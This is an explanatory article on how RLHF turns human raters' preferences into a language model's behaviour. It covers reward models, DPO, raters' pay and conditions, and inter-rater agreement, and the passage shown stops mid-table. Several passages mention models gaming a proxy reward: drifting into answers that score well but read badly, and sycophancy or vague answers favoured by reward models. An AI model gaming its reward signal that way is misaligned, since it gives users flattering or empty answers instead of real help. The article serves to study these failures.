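# Human raters, preference data, and how vague answers get rewarded

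## How people's ratings become a language model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people judge to be better. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its first and longest round of training, mostly on text from the web, teaches it only to predict the next token, which is not the same as answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model with only this first round of training gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3, a model whose further training included learning from preferences, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms,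 then stops.

RLHF accounts for part of that change. Companies pay raters to compare a language model's answers. They use the raters' choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would pick. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because raters influence the language model indirectly, vague or noncommittal answers may come from the raters, their written instructions, or the reward model.

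Most later work builds on a recipe from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The recipe has three steps:

1. Raters write good answers to prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them (about 13,000 prompts).
2. Raters rank answers that the model has produced, and the rankings train a reward model (33,000 prompts).
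3. The language model practises on further prompts, and the reward model scores its attempts (31,000 prompts, with no human judgments attached).

The effect was large enough that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI later said it had trained ChatGPT using the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

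### One prompt, two answers, one choice

Suppose a home baker types, "My sourdough came out dense. I let the dough rise for two hours in an 18 °C kitchen. What went wrong?" The model has already been through the first step, so it can write in the form of an answer. It picks its tokens partly at random, so running the same prompt twice gives two different replies. Answer A is that the bread was dense because two hours is far too short a rise at that temperature. Answer B is that many things affect how bread turns out. A rater reads both and picks A. The record of this comparison contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

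Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by showing raters between four and nine answers at once and asking them to rank them. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. These comparisons overlap heavily because each answer appears in several of them. When the team shuffled them all together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones) after a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

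The record of a rater's choice leaves out important information. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the other one. The reason for the choice is usually missing too. Perhaps the rater liked the diagnosis, the brevity, or the confident tone. Some projects ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer. Anthropic's early work, for instance, used an eight-point scale, but reduced each judgment to a win or loss before training on it.

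### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. Call that number $r(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices, the standard method borrows a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every item in a contest has some hidden strength and that the results reflect those strengths with noise. For answers A and B to the same prompt:

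$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Only the gap counts: add ten points to every answer and the predictions stay put. (Ouyang and colleagues pinned the scale down by shifting it so that the raters' own written answers averaged zero.)

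Training needs a measure of how badly the predictions miss, called a loss. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model in the baker example currently scores A one point above B, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31, when the rater picks A, and $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, when the rater picks B. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the change is proportional to 0.27 if the rater picks A and 0.73 if the rater picks B, so it is larger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability.

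Over many comparisons, these nudges balance out. If raters favour one sort of answer over another 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the scores are about 1 point apart. If they favour it only 55% of the time, the best gap is about 0.2. Even a slight preference, if consistent, therefore gives the favoured sort of answer a small bonus. The formula treats a preference for accuracy the same as one for length or a soothing tone, because the only information it uses about the raters' judgement is which answer won. The reward model has to learn which features of the text go with winning, and it may mistakenly credit a feature that merely happened to accompany good answers.

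A reward model's scores are only a rough guide to raters' preferences, even those of the raters who supplied its training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and of raters in the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

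### Training against the score

Raters take no part in the last step. The language model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score for it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score normally covers the whole answer, so a reply that opens with a good diagnosis and ends in platitudes gets a single score for both parts.

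Left to itself, this process goes wrong. The reward model is only a proxy for the raters, fitted on a limited range of text, and a language model that trains hard enough against it will drift into answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it was before this step, the objective is

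$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers to prompts from the training set $D$. The second is the drift penalty, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the answers the model now gives. The developer sets $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of $0.1 \times \log 10$, or about 0.23 points, so it needs to score at least that much more than the alternatives.

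Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary next-token training on web text, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests. Neither this training nor the penalty corrects the score. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but the score still determines the direction, so if vague answers score slightly higher than they should, training can make them much more common.

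Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solve that for $r$ and the score of an answer turns into a statement about probabilities: it is $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier the answer has become, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The shared term cancels when one score is subtracted from another in the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is a loss that applies directly to the language model:

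$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Each step of direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits an implicit reward model. A bias in the raters' choices reaches the language model whether the reward model is implicit or trained separately.

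### Six answers to the same question

Complaints about evasive or woolly chatbots tend to run several faults together. Here is the baker's question again, with six possible replies.

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Specific | "Two hours is too short at 18 °C. Sourdough usually needs eight hours or more at that temperature. Wait until the dough has grown by at least half before you shape it." |
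| Specific, with well-calibrated uncertainty | "Most likely the dough hadn't risen for long enough: two hours at 18 °C is very short for sourdough. I can't tell from your message whether your starter is healthy. If it takes more than twelve hours to double after a feed, suspect that as well." |
| Vague | "Many things affect how bread turns out, from the ingredients to the technique to the surroundings. Getting the balance right makes a real difference." |
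| Generic | "Use an active starter, work the dough well, let it grow by half before shaping, and bake it in a fully heated oven." |
| Hedged | "It might be that the dough perhaps hadn't risen for quite long enough, though it could possibly be something else." |
| Evasive | "Every baker's path is different! Would you like a simple focaccia recipe instead?" |

A vague answer makes broad statements and few specific claims that anyone could check. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of what reward models favour, gives a similar definition: touching on many aspects superficially instead of giving concrete information that addresses the question. In its example, about the health benefits of exercise, the specific reply is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague reply is that exercise helps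 with weight and supports health. The vague reply is true, and it is hard to see how claims that broad could be false.

A generic answer is one that would suit almost anyone who asked. The example in the table is generic because it would be the same however long the baker had left the dough and however warm the kitchen was, but it isn't vague, because it is full of usable advice. An answer can also be vague without being generic, such as "Your kitchen temperature and your timing both play a part", which does respond to the baker's details.

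A hedge is wording that weakens a claim or states uncertainty about it. The hedged reply contains the right diagnosis under four layers of padding. The well-calibrated reply hedges too ("most likely", "I can't tell"), but each hedge is tied to a particular doubt, and the baker learns how to settle it. A well-calibrated speaker's confidence matches their accuracy, so about 80% of the things they are 80% sure of turn out to be true. Whether a hedge is a fault therefore depends on whether the doubt is real, which the wording alone doesn't show.

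An evasive answer avoids the question by refusing it or changing the subject. It can be quite specific about something else, as the offer of focaccia is.

The most important distinction is between vagueness and stated uncertainty, which are easily confused because both sound cautious. An answer with stated uncertainty makes a definite claim and indicates how confident to be in it, while a vague answer claims almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want stated uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce harm from a model's errors. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says the model should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, which rules out evasion as a default. It also forbids deliberately vague answers meant to avoid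 controversy or placate someone.

Confusing vagueness with hedging would also spoil the measurements. If hedging were measured by counting words such as "might" and "could", the vague reply in the table would pass because it contains no hedges, while the well-calibrated reply would be marked down for "most likely". The remedies also conflict, because penalising every hedge gives the model a reason to state its guesses as facts, while rewarding every hedge gives it a reason to pad. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes, a phrase that combines length with hedging. The doubt was presumably unwarranted on simple questions, but the phrase doesn't show whether the answers also lacked content.

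### Where human ratings stand in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers still start by training on example answers, and they still train on preferences, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. They now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for example whether a maths answer matches the known one or code passes its tests. DeepSeek trained R1, the best-documented early model of this kind, at length on checkable reasoning problems, and in the last stage combined such problems with reward models for general preferences.

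AI graders, language models that judge answers in a rater's place, have taken over much of the rest, largely because they cost less. Lambert puts a single human judgment at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, against less than a cent for an AI grader. Most of the popular public datasets for DPO-style training now consist of AI judgments. AI graders can also mark an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Human judgments are still used, however. Lambert's rule of thumb is that they are noisy but not very biased, whereas AI judgments are consistent but more biased, so their errors tend to push a model in the same direction. Companies widely regard good human data as a competitive advantage, and the leading ones don't disclose how they mix it with AI data.

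Checkable rewards leave little room for vagueness, since a vague reply to an arithmetic problem fails the check. Rewards for advice, such as an answer to the baker's question, and for explanation and most ordinary conversation still depend on a person's preference or a model's imitation of it. Public information about these preferences is limited. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

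## Hiring, paying and supervising the raters

A company that wants human preference data can post tasks on an open marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where crowdworkers choose tasks and are paid for each one. It can recruit a small team, test the candidates and keep those who pass. Or it can hire a data-work firm, which finds people with suitable degrees or work experience, assigns them to a project, pays them and, if necessary, dismisses them. These options overlap. OpenAI recruited its 2022 team partly through a data-work firm, and such firms run their own qualifying tests.

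Hiring, pay and supervision affect whether vague answers get rewarded, because some rating errors are random and others are biased. Random choices give the reward model no useful information, but they favor neither vague nor specific answers. Raters who lack the time or knowledge to check facts may favor whichever answer looks better at a glance, and the reward model will learn that bias if enough raters share it.

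### The firms and what they pay

Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 connect AI developers with credentialed professionals, including coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Outlier belongs to Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Outlier has recruited heavily among reporters short of work, several of whom appear in Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025). AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Respondents named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

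Data on the number of raters is incomplete. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. For Google, The Nation (2025) published an estimate, from someone who works with the raters, of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting firms.

The most detailed history is of GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters for Google's Gemini models. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers for a Guardian investigation, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (2025). By the workers' count, the firm hired 25 "super raters" in 2023 and later had almost 2,000. Most of the early hires were teachers; others were writers or had doctorates in physics. Layoffs through 2025 left roughly 1,500 raters, including the lower-paid "generalists". Tom's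 Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that more than 200 contractors lost their jobs in one round of cuts. Some had heard that the project was winding down, and others thought they were cut for complaining about pay. Google was reportedly also developing an AI model to do the rating. At about the same time, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed over 500 annotators, around a third of that team, and said it was moving towards specialists.

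Specialists cost more. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, gives the rates Outlier advertises for them. These rates are well above the starting pay of GlobalLogic's raters but far below the top of the market.

| Work | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employees of US data-work firms | Median of $14.60 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
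| GlobalLogic generalist raters | From $16 an hour | Casilli |
| GlobalLogic super raters | From $21 an hour | Casilli |
| Journalists rating for Outlier | $17–20 an hour for one, about $35 for another | Nieman Lab |
| Outlier experts in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish | $30–50 an hour | Dawn |
| Mercor contractors of all kinds | About $133 a day each, on average | The Star |
| The best-paid professionals working through brokers | $150 an hour and beyond | Bianet |

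The Mercor figure is just $4 million divided by 30,000. It is less than one hour's pay at the top rate, so either few contractors earn that rate or most work very short days.

Hourly rates also overstate what raters earn, because much of their time is unpaid. Two thirds of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity spend at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% are paid for time when no tasks are available. Over half get no pay for the tests they take to qualify for a project. Outside the United States, pay can be far lower. A Venezuelan in Colombia told AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task across five labelling platforms, although labelling includes a lot of work unrelated to judging answers, such as outlining objects in photographs. Scale says it pays at least the local minimum wage wherever it operates.

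Few sources give the length of a project. The median worker in the American survey had been with their employer for a year. One GlobalLogic rater who started in spring 2024 had worked on five projects by September 2025, an average of three to four months each if they ran one after another. A Philadelphia journalist who had given up freelance assignments for Outlier struggled to find projects there the following summer and took a second part-time job. Because of this turnover, many raters are new to the instructions they are applying at any given time.

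The industry's best-known pay scandal involved workers who labelled harmful text. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, revealed that OpenAI used outsourced workers in Kenya who earned less than that rate. TIME reported that employees of the outsourcing company Sama spent months reading and classifying hate speech and descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, and that their labels taught a detector to recognise such text so that OpenAI could filter it out of ChatGPT's replies and help remove it from the training data. These workers weren't ranking answers, so their case is no evidence about why one style of answer is preferred to another.

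### Two ways of choosing raters

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their hiring in some detail in 2022, and they had done nearly opposite things.

Ouyang and colleagues recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, and put the candidates through four checks:

- Candidates flagged sensitive passages (toxic, sexual, political and so on), and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
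- They ranked several model answers to a prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two and a 6 on the third, but treated these as soft cutoffs and used their judgement to make the final choice. They then trained the successful candidates, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 raters who filled in a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. All 19 agreed that the instructions made clear what to do, and nearly nine in ten said the pay was fair. They were the most satisfied raters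 in any of these accounts, though the client ran the survey and about half the team didn't answer it.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a much looser arrangement. The company invited US-based MTurk workers with the site's "master" qualification to chat with its models and pick the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, and from this group Anthropic kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. It didn't test how well they chose between replies. It reasoned that people who write well and hold interesting conversations probably also judge replies better, and that writing is much easier to spot-check than those choices. A Scale spokesman gave Nieman Lab a similar reason for recruiting journalists, saying that they write well and understand what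 they read. Anthropic largely let raters decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that data from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller, heavily checked dataset.

Anthropic also hired through Upwork, and found that paying by the hour there made it easier to encourage careful conversations than paying by the task on MTurk. But the MTurk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. When the company tried MTurk's general and international workers, the quality seemed considerably lower, though it based this on spot-checks, not a systematic study.

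Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened ones did (77.3% against 72.6%), and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate. This suggests that ordinary contractors from those suppliers, given the same instructions, would have ranked the models similarly. It doesn't make the screen useless, since the screen had several aims, including sensitivity to harmful text. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, which the company called poor next to OpenAI's results, and this looks like some evidence for screening.

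Each policy selects raters with particular tastes. Screening on agreement with researchers selects people who share the researchers' preferences. If the researchers favor careful, qualified prose, the raters will tend to favor it too, and the data will look more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligns a model with a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves. Screening on writing selects people who are sensitive to good prose, but neither test measured whether a rater would catch a false claim.

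Anthropic's raters often didn't check facts. The company told them that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest replies, but it didn't expect much fact-checking. The raters often preferred replies containing dead web links, even though a link takes seconds to check. A dead link is a concrete false detail rather than a vague claim, and presumably these replies won because the links made them look well sourced. Careless rating can therefore favour made-up detail instead of vagueness.

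### OpenAI's contractors in 2026

The most recent accounts of this work are two reports in the technology publication 404 Media. The first, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), draws on leaked guides, internal chat channels and real prompts. Hundreds of contractors take tasks from a dashboard. Each task begins with a real conversation between a ChatGPT user and the chatbot, sometimes with a summary of the user's past questions and where they live. The rater summarises what the user seems to want before rating and criticising a set of possible replies. The project's aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and stopping it from talking as though it were human. According to one guide, an excellent response should "understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance" and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

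The dashboard doesn't show usernames, and OpenAI filters conversations to remove personal details, though it concedes that some get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers rated replies to their own questions, so they knew what they wanted to find out. A Project Lily rater judges replies to a stranger, which can make it harder to see that an answer is too generic. If the home baker from the previous section had typed the sourdough question into ChatGPT, the rater would have to notice the two hours and the 18 °C to see why a list of standard tips falls short. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their own data, since their raters had to infer what customers meant. Writing the summary first ought to help, because the rater has to decide what the user wants before any reply can influence that decision. Cox's report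 doesn't include a comparison of ratings made with and without the summary.

The second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), covers a wider set of OpenAI projects, some with more than ten thousand contractors. All three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed said the rules forbid them to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One of the three admitted using AI and shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

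Other contractors enforce the rules by reviewing the raters' work. They may not use AI detection software, which their rules consider unreliable, and the ban on AI tools applies to them too, including Grammarly and machine translation. They look for repeated words, suspicious punctuation such as too many em dashes, and tasks finished very quickly, and they must judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, because that would teach people how to hide it, but this also means that a rater they wrongly suspect can't learn what to change.

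When a rater hands the work to a chatbot, the developer pays for a human preference and records it as one, but gets an AI grader's preference instead. AI graders' errors tend to run in one direction, as Lambert notes, so a lot of undetected AI use could bias the data. Whether it would favour vague answers depends on which answers the chatbot tends to prefer. Cox doesn't say how many people were dismissed or estimate how many ratings were affected, but one contractor claimed to see people using AI "all the time".

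Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies. This person described choosing answers at random without paying attention, or deliberately choosing the worst one to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives some idea of whether that doubt is justified. Suppose that conscientious raters prefer a specific answer to a vague one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1 point. If one rater in ten picks at random instead, the specific answer is chosen 71% of the time and the gap shrinks to about 0.89. If one in ten always picks the answer a conscientious rater would have rejected, the specific answer is chosen 68% of the time and the gap is about 0.78. Raters of this second kind would have to supply half of the ratings before the two answers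 tied. Noise like this weakens every preference in the data, so it is a poor explanation for a preference for vague answers in particular.

A single rater has more influence in a smaller workforce, though. Anthropic's 20 or so most prolific crowdworkers supplied, on average, about 4% of its early data each. A saboteur among them, or more plausibly someone with a strong preference for cautious prose, would have affected the data far more than one contractor among ten thousand.

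### Deadlines, unfamiliar subjects and unclear targets

Most of what follows is testimony. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. Those respondents included content moderators and search raters as well as people who compare chatbot answers. The GlobalLogic workers' accounts come from ten interviews. Google says that its raters' judgments help measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if that is right, a skewed measurement could mislead the people who decide which version of a model to release.

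Raters repeatedly mention time limits. One GlobalLogic rater in the investigation that Casilli reprinted had 30 minutes for each task when she began. About six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each, sometimes more. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, described a limit of ten minutes. At 250 words a minute, reading two 500-word answers takes four minutes. Managers first told Rebecca Jackson-Artis that quality mattered more than quantity. They later began pressing her to work faster, and two months after that a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". In the survey, more than half of the workers whose tasks come with an estimated time said that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

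Checking facts is the slowest part of the job, so hurried raters probably cut it first. The journalists who rate for Outlier compared their fact-checking to spot-checking a news story, in which they look up the figures, proper nouns and stated facts. A vague answer has hardly any of these, so a spot-check rarely finds an error in it, while a specific answer can fail on one wrong date. Hurried raters who still check a little may therefore favour vague answers, but those who have stopped checking altogether may favour more detailed ones, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did with their dead links.

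The interviews and the survey can't settle this because they recorded what raters thought of their working conditions, not which answers they chose. The rater whose time was halved said the cut made her question the quality of her own work. A proper test would randomly assign raters 15 or 30 minutes to judge the same pairs of answers, plant an error in some of the specific answers, and compare the two groups' choices.

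Lack of expertise could do similar damage, and longer deadlines would only partly fix it. In the survey, 87% of workers said they are regularly assigned tasks they haven't been adequately trained for. Google used to let its contractors skip prompts that were beyond their expertise. In December 2024 it stopped allowing this, including for healthcare prompts, and told raters to judge the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One super rater said he gets several questions a day that he isn't qualified to handle. He said he had recently had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he had "no knowledge" of either.

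Under the old rule, a prompt on astrophysics that nobody in the pool understood produced no data. Under the new rule, raters judge the answer on whatever a layperson can follow, which is likely to mean its structure, its tone and how plausible it sounds. The rater's note does little to limit the harm unless Google gives such ratings less weight. Google could compare the winning answers to specialist prompts before and after the rule changed in December 2024 to see whether they became less specific, but the raters' accounts include no such comparison. Hiring credentialed experts at $50 or $150 an hour is an expensive remedy, and it works only if the supplier matches the expert to the prompt.

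Raters also complain that they don't know how their employers judge them. Only 14% of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found the measures for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some never learn why a reviewer rejected their work. Of those surveyed, 31% had been suspended at some point, most of them without pay, and firms often use automated systems to flag workers. One such suspension kept a former Outlier worker off the job for three months, until a manager lifted it without giving a reason.

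If a rater in that position is likely to be checked on whether other raters chose the same answer, they have good reason to choose the answer they think most people would pick, even when they have a well-founded preference for another. This could favor conventional, inoffensive answers. However, this is only a guess about incentives, since the survey covered how clear the targets were, not how people changed their ratings to meet them.

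GlobalLogic had several people rate the same case, and when they disagreed, they held a consensus meeting to resolve the difference. One rater said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told the Guardian that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation tend to sway such groups and may skew the results. Researchers told the newspaper that working together can also improve accuracy. One rater may, for instance, have spotted an error that the other missed. Either way, the final record contains two matching ratings in place of a disagreement, and anyone who later uses agreement between raters as a sign of reliable data will count that pair in the data's favor.

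## Collecting the judgments and checking their reliability

A rater who prefers the specific diagnosis of the baker's dense sourdough to a vague reply can express that preference in several formats, each of which records only part of the judgment. The rater might pick the diagnosis over the vague reply, rank it first among several answers, give it 6 out of 7, call it "much better", or write a note on what the vague reply left out.

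| Format | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pick between two answers | Which answer won | The margin, the reason, and whether either answer was any good |
| Ranking of several answers | The order, and so a winner for every pair | The gaps between places |
| Score from 1 to 7 | A level of quality for each answer on its own | Small differences, because two decent answers often get the same score |
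| Strength of preference | Which answer won, and roughly by how much | The reason, and a common scale (one rater's "slightly" may be another's "much") |
| Written critique | The reason, and often the passage at fault | Speed, and an easy way to turn the judgment into a number |

Developers often discard more of the judgment after collecting it. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's raters indicated how strongly they preferred one response to another. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and reduced the rest to wins and losses. The training data therefore contained no ties, and a modest preference counted as much as an overwhelming one.

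When Ouyang and colleagues tested their models, they also asked raters to give each answer a score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no flags. The flags covered faults such as made-up information and harmful advice, and whether the answer expressed an opinion. An earlier flag for "potentially harmful" answers had required too much guesswork about how people would use the answers, so the team replaced it with narrower questions. None of the eleven flags covers a lack of content. A rater would probably mark no faults in the vague reply to the baker, unless they decided that it failed the task altogether, but they would flag a specific reply with one invented detail.

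Projects also choose how much text each judgment covers. On compar:IA, a French government website, members of the public chat with two unnamed models at once (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). They can vote for one conversation as a whole or react to individual messages. A vote on the whole conversation doesn't show whether one evasive message decided it.

### When scores and picks conflict

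Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether two of these formats lead to the same result. They collected two independent sets of judgments on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. For one set, raters scored each answer from 1 to 7. For the other, raters compared two answers to the same prompt and either picked one or called them equal. Both sets of raters had to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgement. Since a pair of scores implies a preference (a 5 beats a 4), the researchers could check whether the two formats agreed.

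On 500 pairs judged by people, the two formats agreed 40.6% of the time and conflicted 59.4% of the time. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. Scores lead to many ties because raters bunch them near the top of the scale, and when two answers get the same score, any preference between them is lost. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and the human raters gave a large share of them a perfect 7.

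The 59.4% also needs a baseline, because raters disagree even when they use the same format. The researchers compared a fourth rater's picks with the verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side had called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between the two formats is 63.1%, so ordinary differences in human judgement could explain much of the conflict. The conflict was also concentrated in pairs that raters saw as close in quality.

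The paper's examples don't establish whether raters favor detailed answers more when scoring answers or when choosing between them. In one case, raters gave the denser answer a higher score but picked the more accurate one. In another, raters picked an answer for its density and found the alternative dull, but the dense answer scored much lower than the alternative when raters scored it on its own.

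The team then measured how each format affected a model's answers. There were too few human judgments to train on, so GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, supplied 24,600 scores and 46,500 picks. The team trained one reward model on the scores and another on the picks. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and the researchers kept the answer that each reward model scored highest. People compared these answers with those of DaVinci-003, another OpenAI model.

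When people judged by picking, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, answers selected with the score-trained reward model won 39.2%, and answers selected with the pick-trained one won 45.1%. When people judged by scoring, answers selected with the score-trained model gained about 5 points over ordinary Alpaca and those selected with the pick-trained model gained about 4, so training on picks no longer gave an advantage. Bansal and colleagues conclude that testing in a given format favours the model trained in that format. The results support this for picks, but for scores the difference is under one percentage point, which is well within chance for 553 prompts. A company that trains and tests with picks may still overestimate how much its model has improved.

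### Agreement and chance

The usual check on reliability is to give the same pair of answers to two raters and count how often they agree. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. That is less impressive than it looks, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

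Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With two equally popular options, $p_e$ is 0.5, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of $(0.73 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.46$. This means the researchers' agreement was 46% of the way from chance to perfect. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

A 73% agreement rate differs from a 73% preference for the specific answer. If every rater independently had a 73% chance of picking the specific answer, two raters would both pick it 53% of the time and both reject it 7% of the time, so they would agree on only about 61% of pairs.

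Kappa can mislead when one response is rare. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about someone's preferences, one rater accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because raters who accepted pairs at those rates would agree just as often by chance. The same problem would arise if raters were asked to flag vague answers and flagged very few.

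Recent projects report agreement close to or below OpenAI's 2022 figures. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness and safety. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) checks AI graders against panels of people. *AttuneBench* (2026) tests emotional intelligence using three raters' preferences between replies in personal conversations. In the table, "about" marks a kappa calculated from the agreement rate, assuming two equally popular options.

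| Who judged what | Agreement | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened raters, general prompts | 72.6% | about 0.45 | Ouyang and colleagues |
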